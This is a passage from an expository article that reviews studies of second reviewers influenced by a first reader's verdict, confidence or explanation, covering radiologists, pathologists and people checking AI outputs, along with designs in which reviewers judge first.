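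Finding more cancers may not always help the patient. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues say that some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime, so some of the extra detections may lead to treatment she didn't need. They also warn that first readers might read differently if no colleague read after them, which would change the comparison with a single reader.

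These blinded readings weren't fully independent. The second radiologist couldn't see the first radiologist's verdict, but both could see whether the technologist who took the mammogram would have recalled the woman. A misleading note from the technologist could have pushed both radiologists towards the same mistake.

### A colleague who only raises alarms

The Dutch programme has since tested the effect of those notes. A team led by Tanya Geertse of the Dutch Expert Centre for Screening reported the results in *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists* (2021). Technologists looked at each woman's mammograms first and flagged anything suspicious. According to Health Imaging, radiologists saw the warnings in some months and not in others. The warnings again included no stated confidence.

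Radiologists who saw the warnings recalled 1,372 women and found 360 cancers. Those who didn't see them recalled 1,140 women and found 349 cancers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?*, the groups had 56,305 and 53,291 women, respectively. Per 10,000 women, radiologists who saw the warnings recalled 30 more (244 against 214) and found no more cancers (64 against 65).

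Seeing an earlier opinion lowered the number of recalls in the double-reading comparison but raised it here. Both results make sense if people follow what the earlier reviewer tells them. Another radiologist's verdict is "normal" for about 97 women in 100, so seeing it mostly reassures the second reader. A technologist's warning is always a reason to recall, and the absence of one may not count for much with a radiologist who has more training. To predict the effect of a visible verdict, a designer would therefore need to know which verdict people will see most often and which one they will take seriously.

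The warnings had some value. In the blinded months, staff met every six weeks to compare the technologists' warnings with the radiologists' verdicts, and could still recall a woman. Coolen and colleagues describe similar meetings, in which a supervising radiologist reviewed cases that a technologist had flagged and both radiologists had passed, despite being able to see the technologist's opinion. The supervising radiologist recalled 22 women. Six of them had cancer, which is a small number but a higher proportion than among the radiologists' own recalls.

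### Whose verdict people follow

Screening data from Scotland show that the first reader's identity also matters. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 sets of mammograms that 11 readers in the north-east of the country examined between 2015 and 2020. The second reader was blinded at first but could choose to see the first reader's verdict and name. A third reader settled disagreements.

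The study used Cohen's kappa to measure how often each pair agreed. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.58. If two people judge independently, their kappa should be about the same whichever of them goes first, but in Scotland pairs agreed more when the more experienced reader went first. Agreement had a moderate correlation, about 0.4, with the gap in experience. For four of the ten readers with enough data, agreement with the same partners differed depending on who read first.

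Junior readers are probably right to give weight to a senior colleague's verdict if senior readers are more accurate, but their deference keeps cases from reaching the arbitrator. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. This saves the arbitrator time, but agreement alone doesn't show which of the cases that skipped arbitration needed another look.

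Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers or recall more women, but this is weak evidence that deference is harmless. The 81 pairs found 712 cancers, or about nine per pair, which is too few to reveal a moderate loss. The researchers also had too few interval cancers to analyse, and could not tell which second readers had looked at the first verdict. They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as second readers who see the first verdict, because they would learn from it. That is reasonable as long as nobody counts the trainee's agreement as a second opinion.

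### Second opinions on skin biopsies

A randomised trial led by Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, comes closer than mammography screening records to showing what a reader would have said about the same case without the first verdict. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports that 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from biopsies, each examined slides from 18 moles or melanomas and classified each lesion from I (benign) to V (the most advanced invasive melanoma in the scheme).

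At least a year later, the pathologists examined the same 18 cases again. They were not told that the slides were the same, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of cases, they now saw a real diagnosis from another dermatopathologist. For the others, they were told that no earlier diagnosis was available. The trial did not test the effect of seeing the first reviewer's stated confidence.

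People often change their minds when they look at a difficult slide again, so the cases shown without an earlier diagnosis provide the baseline. When dermatopathologists saw a diagnosis more severe than their own first one, they were 1.52 times as likely as at baseline to move to a more severe class (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73). When they saw a less severe one, they were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class (1.19 to 1.59). If 20% of diagnoses would have become more severe anyway, a ratio of 1.52 would raise that to about 30%.

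Before the trial, 31% of the participants said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. As a group, they were wrong. The Hospitalist (2022) gives their ratio for moving to a more severe class as 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who said they were somewhat influenced, and the difference could be due to chance. The two groups' ratios for moving to a less severe class were nearly identical. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether visible verdicts affect them.

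The earlier diagnosis also drew people away from correct answers. Among those who had been right the first time, a more severe diagnosis on the form nearly doubled the chance that they would move up (a ratio of 1.96). Among those who had been wrong, the ratio was 1.46. The difference may reflect a lower baseline rather than people being easier to sway when they are right, since someone with the right answer probably has less reason to move up on a second look. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% gives a ratio of 2, while a slightly larger rise in percentage points, from 25% to 37%, gives a ratio of about 1.5. For moves to a less severe class, the ratios were about the same whether the person had been right (1.37) or wrong (1.32).

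#### How far the trial reaches

The researchers always showed participants a diagnosis that differed from their own earlier one. That was a sensible way to detect influence, since a matching diagnosis would have given participants no reason to change their answer. But it means the trial doesn't measure the net effect of real first opinions. If a participant had been right the first time, the diagnosis on the form had to be wrong, so any influence could only do harm. In ordinary practice, many first opinions would be right and would match the second doctor's own diagnosis.

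Participants who had been wrong the first time could gain from seeing a different diagnosis, and single diagnoses of these slides were often wrong. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compares single diagnoses with an expert consensus. Dermatopathologists' diagnoses differed from the consensus for 69% of moderately abnormal moles, 48% of severely abnormal moles and melanomas that had not yet invaded, and 44% of the thinnest invasive melanomas. General pathologists' diagnoses differed from it more often in all of these classes.

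With error rates that high, an equally qualified colleague's disagreement is good evidence that a doctor may be wrong, and it should often make the doctor much less sure. The trial therefore shows that people are influenced, but it can't show that they are influenced too much. To test that, researchers would need to give some doctors first opinions that are right as often as they are in practice, and compare their overall accuracy with that of doctors who see no first opinion.

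Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, thinks the effects may have been so large because these biopsies are hard to diagnose. Second opinions would probably shift less on clear cases. She adds that people most need second opinions on hard cases.

The trial shows that a second doctor who has seen the first diagnosis does not give an independent opinion, so Elmore wants second reviewers to start without the first report. But more than 60% of the participants said they would rather have it. Ruifeng Guo, a Mayo Clinic pathologist who commented on the trial for The Hospitalist, also has reservations about withholding the report, because it sometimes contains critical information. A laboratory could partly address his objection by sharing the findings without the diagnosis, though some findings would reveal the diagnosis.

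### A colleague's confidence

None of these studies showed the second reviewer a colleague's stated confidence. The radiologists saw a verdict, a warning or a name, and the dermatopathologists saw a diagnosis. Like the experiments by Bahrami and by Koriat, the studies therefore provide no direct evidence on what happens when someone reads "recall, 60% confident" from a colleague before giving their own verdict.

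The Dutch suspicion grades are the closest thing to a stated confidence. In the blinded months, about 7% of recalls graded low suspicion turned out to be cancer, while the published totals imply about 29% for the other recalls. The grade is therefore informative, much as a stated confidence would be, but it has only a few levels and describes the finding more than the reader's certainty about it.

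Klompenhouwer and colleagues' results suggest that people who see only a verdict follow it even when little evidence supports it. In blinded months, the two radiologists disagreed on 9.0 low-suspicion recalls per 1,000 women, roughly four-fifths of all such recalls. In informed months they disagreed on 4.3, slightly under half. Some of the extra agreement made no difference to the outcome, because the programme would have recalled the woman whatever the second reader said. But low-suspicion recalls were the cases where the first verdict was weakest and an independent judgement was most useful.

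The grades did help in choosing which disagreements to arbitrate. In the blinded group, sending only low-suspicion disputes to a third radiologist avoided six recalls per 1,000 women and missed 0.2 cancers, or about 30 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Arbitrating the remaining disputes avoided another six recalls but missed another 0.5 cancers, or only 12 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. These ratios are imprecise because the numbers of cancers are small. The grades were also used only after both readers had finished, so the results don't show whether a second reader who saw "recall, low suspicion" would resist a weak verdict better than one who saw only "recall".

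## Second reviewers who see an AI's verdict, confidence or evidence

A second reader usually sees a radiologist's recall decision without a stated confidence, but an AI can attach one to every verdict. Researchers can also show different parts of an AI's output to different people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with people who checked sentences much like the one about the town bridge.

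The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority answer counted as the truth. The AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, matched that answer 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, working without the AI, matched it 80.6% of the time by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, but the AI is ahead on either figure.)

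### Giving people the sentences the AI is unsure about

The AI lost its lead over the people's majority verdict where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdict on these 280 sentences and kept the AI's on the other 1,638. This combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, better than either the AI or the people alone.

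Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review is called routing. The gain here was small because only 280 of the 1,918 sentences qualified for review. The AI got about 169 of those right and people got about 200, so routing added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

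This was a blinded second review, in which people saw nothing from the AI. The AI's confidence still improved the result.

### Ten ways to review a doubtful sentence

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences. This is a hard test because the AI is less accurate on these sentences than the people are. Its verdict might mislead them, but the web pages it found could still be useful.

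Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, rated sentences over the same period. One group worked unaided, and each of the others had one of the nine forms of assistance. The table sorts the forms by what people saw and gives the share of individual ratings that were correct. "Unclear" means the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
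|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (unclear) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (unclear) |
| Verdict | Unclear | Better | Unclear |
| Verdict and confidence | Unclear | Better | Worse |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Unclear | Better | Unclear |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (unclear) | 86% | About 45% |
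| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Unclear | 84% | Worse |
| Two arguments, one for each answer | 64.9% (unclear) | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column is a catch rate, since a person who answers correctly when the AI is wrong has disagreed with its verdict. Unaided people caught 61.5% of the AI's errors. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict caught only about 45%, calculated from the other two figures in that row. But they did much better than unaided people when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

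The search results with selected quotations were the only form that clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People could use the evidence the AI had found without learning its conclusion. The search results alone did not help, so the AI's choice of quotations probably mattered.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for over-reliance. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, which is not very strong evidence when the study compared nine forms of assistance with the unaided group. The loss of accuracy among people who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning had a p-value below 0.001.

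People who saw two opposing arguments did no better than unaided people, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the AI to argue both sides, so an AI with that training might help more.

The best form of assistance also depends on which cases people receive. When the AI was more confident, some of the other forms worked better than the quotations, presumably because the AI's conclusions were more often right. But on those cases the AI alone was more accurate than any group of people, with or without its help.

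### Was it the verdict or the confidence?

The paper's abstract blames over-reliance on explanations, confidence and verdicts together. The experiment can only partly separate them.

In two pairs of groups, people saw the same verdict with or without the AI's confidence, and seeing the confidence did not consistently make them worse at catching AI errors. In the first pair, people who saw the verdict and the confidence had 30% lower odds of catching an error than unaided people. The odds were between 16% and 29% lower for people who saw only the verdict, a difference from unaided people that could be due to chance. In the second pair, where people also saw the evidence and reasoning, the odds were 47% lower with the confidence and 54% lower without it.

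Jain and colleagues compared each group with the unaided group but did not report a direct comparison within the pairs. The differences within the pairs are small and point in opposite directions. The experiment therefore shows that a verdict with its reasoning leads to over-reliance, but it does not show whether the confidence increases or reduces that over-reliance.

These people could also learn little from the confidence. It varied only from 50% to 62% on the 280 sentences, which routing had selected for their low confidence, so "low (60%)" added almost nothing for someone who knew that they got only doubtful cases.

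People who saw a label of "low" beside the AI's reasoning and verdict still caught fewer errors than people who saw nothing, even though the label should have warned them to trust their own judgement. We can't tell from these comparisons whether "false, 95% confident" would have a stronger effect.

### Practice, pay and time

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided people.

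Practice probably explains part of that two-point difference. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, whereas the people who saw the quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a third round, unaided people were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. By then the quotations no longer helped:

| Who decided the low-confidence sentences in the third round | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
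|---|---|
| Unaided people | 90.3% |
| People who saw search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People who saw evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| People who saw all of these and the confidence | 88.9% |

These figures are also majority votes, but with fewer ratings per sentence, so they are only roughly comparable with the 91.3%. In the third round, the group that saw everything did clearly worse than the unaided group on the low-confidence sentences, with 70.0% of individual ratings right instead of 74.1%. The group that saw everything except the confidence had a smaller loss, if any, and it could be due to chance. This hints that the confidence did harm, but the results with everything shown and with only the confidence hidden are again too close to be sure.

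Assistance that helps a beginner can therefore become useless or harmful as that person gains skill. The experiment doesn't show why, but a more skilled reviewer is right more often without help, so the AI's correct verdicts help less and its wrong ones can do more harm.

Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among unaided people, the bonus raised the catch rate from 61.4% to 67.1%. But when the AI was wrong, people who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people.

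Every form of assistance made people slower, and showing the confidence seemed to slow them further, so rushing does not explain why they over-relied on the AI. They spent some of this time reading what the AI had written, and may have learned more about its argument than about the sentence. As in the circuit-board study, the time a reviewer spends on a case is a poor sign of how well they checked it.

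### What an explanation adds

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already raised concerns about explanations. The study gave 80 people claims that others had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claim, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw a ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages. The explanation included ChatGPT's verdict but not its confidence.

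People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, those who saw the passages 73%, and those who saw the explanation 74%. The explanation cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. The two kinds of help differed in accuracy when the results were split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
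|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for each answer | 73% | 56% |

People who saw both the explanation and the passages were not clearly better at catching errors than people who saw only the explanation, although they took as long as people who saw only the passages. Opposing explanations helped people catch errors but also led them to make more mistakes when ChatGPT was right.

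Each group had only 16 people, and the experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. When people caught a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's burial false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be rarer but harder to catch.

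Si and colleagues always showed the explanation with the verdict, so their experiment can't isolate what the explanation adds to the verdict. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 real cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and could divide the points again. A random half of the students also saw the AI's reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

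According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy means the probability that a student gave to the correct diagnosis. Elsewhere the paper reports effects in the same directions but of different sizes. Its main results table gives a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, and the text beside the table gives 6.0 and 4.4.

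Based on the abstract's figures, explanations improve average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. When it is right 73.4% of the time, they add about 1.9 points. If the effects stayed the same on doubtful cases where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, the benefit would fall to about 0.8 points. This may be one reason the AI's reasoning helped so little when people checked low-confidence sentences at DeepMind.

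Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Without an explanation, students acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate on the cases it got right and 75.8% accurate on the cases it got wrong. With an explanation, these figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. Students could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. Explanations made both kinds of advice more persuasive but hardly improved students' ability to tell them apart.

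The students who lost most were those whose first diagnosis was correct. The average probability they gave that diagnosis was 79.9% before they saw wrong advice. It fell to 35.7% if the AI gave no reasons and to 21.3% if it did. The wrong verdict caused most of the drop, and the explanation added to it. Students whose first diagnosis was wrong gained 13.8 points from explanations when the AI was right.

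#### Probabilities instead of a single answer

The same experiment comes closer than the DeepMind study to isolating the effect of stated confidence. Half of the students saw a single diagnosis, while the other half saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis, 30% for a second and 10% for a third.

| What students saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average at 73.4% AI accuracy |
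|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One diagnosis and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

When shown without an explanation, the probabilities made students follow the AI less closely. As a result, students did 3.3 points worse when the AI was right and 7.8 points better when it was wrong. Because the AI was right much more often than wrong, the two effects almost exactly cancelled out. The 2020 experiments on trust calibration had a similar result: people who saw an AI's confidence trusted the AI more appropriately but did not make better decisions.

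A doctor who cares more about catching the AI's errors than about average accuracy might still prefer to see the probabilities. The benefit shrank when students also saw an explanation, perhaps because a convincing one made an uncertain answer seem certain.

The probabilities also revealed the AI's second and third choices, one of which may have been right when the first was wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing confidence. The table behind these figures lists the same numbers of cases as the paper's comparison of explanations, although the two comparisons split the students differently. That may be a copying error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

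### When an AI reads the mammogram first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Strasbourg University Hospital that used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read them first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms with the boxes visible. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own, and their decision was final.

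The boxes looked the same whether they came from the AI or a person, and they didn't show how confident the first reader was. Sossavi and colleagues randomly chose the first reader and whether to tell the second reader who it was. One co-author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

A table in the paper sets the first reader's result against the second reader's in 1,760 readings, each of one breast.

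| First reading | Number | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| Correctly saw no cancer | 998 | 943 | 55 |
| Correctly flagged a cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 first-reader errors (48%) and introduced 68 new ones. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 82.9%. Nearly all the corrections were cancelled false alarms, and the second readers found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed.

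The study can show whether second readers treated the AI differently from a colleague, but not whether they would have done better without seeing the first reader's boxes, because all of them saw the boxes.

#### Overturning the AI

Second readers were more willing to overturn the AI's errors than a colleague's. In the paper's regression table, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first as when a colleague did, adjusted for whether the first reading was correct. The abstract gives this ratio as 2.05.

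The radiologists may have been more sceptical of the AI, but its errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers cancelled 63% of its false alarms over coarse, harmless calcium deposits, which it often marked, but only 21% of those over harmless lumps. A trained radiologist reading first has already dismissed the obvious false alarms, so the remaining errors are likely to be difficult. The regression treats all errors alike, so it can't adjust for this difference in difficulty.

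The effect of telling second readers the first reader's identity is easier to interpret, because disclosure was randomized. In the same regression table, the odds of a correct final decision were 58% higher when second readers knew who the first reader was (95% interval 17% to 114%). The text and abstract report that corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers knew that the first reader was the AI. These percentages match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they are probably shares of all readings, including those with no error to correct, rather than shares of errors caught.

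Before the study, the radiologists read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. The summary gave them reason to be wary of the AI's boxes, but they could use it only if they knew which boxes came from the AI. Reviewers who haven't read such a summary might benefit less from knowing the source.

Second readers also dismissed 13 correctly flagged cancers, all flagged by the AI rather than a colleague. Scepticism about the AI may have contributed, but knowing the source can't be the main reason, because seven of the dismissals happened when the second reader knew it and six when they didn't. The tumours were mostly small or subtle, and the AI's many false alarms may have drawn attention away from them. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI could display its confidence to prevent such mistakes, but they didn't test this.

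#### Why easier corrections did not help

Despite the extra corrections, the final decisions were worse when the AI read first. The abstract obscures the reason, because the figures it gives for the AI as first reader are those for the final decisions after the second reading. The results section reports both:

| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Accuracy of final decision |
|---|---|---|
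| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The second readers added almost seven points after the AI and only half a point after a colleague, but the AI had made many more errors for them to correct. The researchers had set its sensitivity close to the radiologists', but it raised far more false alarms. In a population where 0.6% of cases are cancer, the paper estimates 208 recalls per 1,000 screens with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first.

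Recall rates in real screening programmes would be lower than either figure. The radiologists in the study had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and cancer was so common among the cases that they were probably more alert than usual. The comparison between the AI and the radiologists is more reliable than the rates.

#### Too much trust or too little

Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers left about half of all false alarms in place, but they found no sign that these readers deferred more to an AI than to a person. They contrast their results with the usual concern about automation bias. The earlier studies they cite include *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues examined how an AI's suggested suspicion grades affect radiologists' readings.

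Doctors can also pay too little attention to an AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Its index compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds of switching to the correct advice. An index of 1 means the two are equally common. In the study of MRI scans, the index was 6.94, so doctors who were wrong mostly kept their answers even when the AI's advice was correct.

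The other measures also varied by type of examination, and the AI influenced X-ray readings most. These measures describe how doctors respond to the AI's advice, but they don't isolate the effect of stated confidence. As with the logic puzzles, they compare the doctors' final decisions with their first ones, and people who have committed to an answer are slow to change it.

### The average over many experiments

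Results differ so much between tasks that averages are useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

People with an AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), so a typical person with the AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But people with an AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In most of these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an informed second reviewer does.

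The average includes both gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better on their own (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, for example, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%.

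Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the routing result from Jain and colleagues at DeepMind. Assistance could make people and the AI together more accurate than the AI alone only after the researchers had found the sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI.

Neither stating the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference to the average result. This comparison is weak evidence about either, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems. Showing confidence could help in some experiments and harm in others, as it did with the blurred pictures, and leave the average unchanged.

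AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, but a newer analysis by the researchers behind the 2024 one still found a loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). There had been early signs that the losses might disappear, since the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI.

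The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern is very similar to the earlier one, so better AI has apparently not made people better at combining its judgement with their own. The experiments cover many kinds of work besides reviewing, and the average doesn't separate the effect of seeing the AI's verdict from the effect of seeing its confidence.

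In the 2026 analysis, unlike in the earlier one, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This finding is exploratory, and it doesn't conflict with the results from the medical students. Explanations raised their average accuracy too, but also made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

Feedback may help explain why results on explanations differ. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Explanations were associated with combinations that beat both the person and the AI in studies where people found out whether their decisions had been right, and with losses in studies where they didn't. The pattern is tentative because no experiment in the reanalysis varied feedback and explanations to test it. People may have to see some convincing explanations turn out wrong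 before they learn to check them.

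## Judging first and seeing the other verdict afterwards

In most of the experiments with fact-checkers and mammograms, people saw the AI's output while they were still forming their own view. A review system can instead have the second reviewer judge the case alone and record a verdict and a confidence first. The system saves that entry, then shows the first reviewer's verdict and confidence and lets the second reviewer change the answer. It saves any revised answer as a new entry and keeps the original.

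Sequential experiments on advice use much the same routine. Between their first and second answers, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also had to select the features that the AI had highlighted, to show that they had read its explanation.

Judging first preserves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment. It also protects the reviewer's own search, because they haven't yet seen a verdict that could make searching seem unnecessary. But the extra step may take time, and people who have committed to an answer tend to give advice too little weight. The software also has to enforce the order, whereas second readers in the Scottish screening programme could choose to look at the first verdict before giving their own.

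### Three entries for one photograph

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a photograph of the town bridge's opening is genuine. A reviewer enters "genuine, 70%". The system then shows the AI's answer, "fake, 90%", and the reviewer changes their answer to "fake, 60%".

An auditor who saw only the AI's answer and the reviewer's last entry would think two reviewers had agreed. In the full log, they disagreed until one saw the other's answer, so the reviewer's independent vote was "genuine".

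The log also shows that the reviewer moved from a 30% chance of "fake" to 60%, halfway to the AI's 90%. If both confidences are calibrated, the AI's and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, and such photographs are as likely to be real as fake, then combining the AI's odds of 9 to 1 for "fake" with the reviewer's initial 7 to 3 against gives about 3.9 to 1, or a 79% chance that the photograph is fake. On those assumptions, the reviewer was right to switch but stayed too close to the first answer. The reviewer may have had a good reason, such as knowing that the AI does badly on old photographs, so a space for reasons in the log would help.

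If the photograph later turns out to be genuine, the auditor knows that the reviewer first judged it correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong verdict. In an ordinary informed review, the auditor couldn't tell whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. If the photograph turns out to be fake, the AI corrected the reviewer.

Checking whether the reviewer's 70% was calibrated takes many cases. With several hundred, the first entries show the reviewer's calibration and blinded catch rate, and the changes show how many mistakes the AI's answers corrected and how many they caused.

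*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI models that write, protect and test software, proposes a measure of dependence between a machine and its checker: the share of the machine's own errors that the checker misses, divided by the share of separately planted errors that the checker misses. If a fact-checker misses 40% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. If the fact-checker recorded those verdicts before seeing the AI's answers, the answers can't have caused the difference. Either the fact-checker and the AI share blind spots, or the planted errors were easier to spot. Judging first makes a shared blind spot easier to detect, though it doesn't remove it.

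### Making people answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people rely less on an AI's mistakes when the system forces them to think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In one of three "forcing" designs, people had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. Another made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked. None of the forcing designs showed the AI's confidence.

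When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Over all questions, accuracy was nearly the same in the ordinary and forcing designs (56% and 57%), which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right.

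Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show the effect of answering first by itself. Later work has not settled this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies forcing in AI-assisted writing, but does not include a design in which people answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing may worsen automation bias.

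### Experts who rarely changed their answers

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied only when reviewers saw the other verdict. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or above, so the radiologists saw both a verdict and a confidence. Eleven saw these from the start, while the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

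The radiologists who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% versus 90%). When they disagreed with it, they switched only about 5% of the time. They may have been attached to their first answers, or reluctant to reopen a case they had just finished.

Final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time in this group and 91% in the group that saw the AI from the start. Both figures are high because most findings were absent from most X-rays. The gap was wider for findings that the AI flagged, which the radiologists reported 65% of the time in this group and 71% in the other. The gap almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder for those whatever the AI's answer.

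The experiment also offers a rare way to separate the effect of the AI's verdict from that of the confidence shown beside it. Findings at 60–65% confidence were flagged and those at 55–59% were not, although the confidence levels were nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the flagged findings and 20% of the unflagged ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. In the group that judged first, the difference was 15 points (40% and 25%). Those radiologists hardly revised anything, so most of their 15-point difference probably reflects real differences between the findings. The other group's additional 13 points are a rough estimate of how much the flag itself swayed radiologists who could also see that the AI's confidence was barely high enough for a flag.

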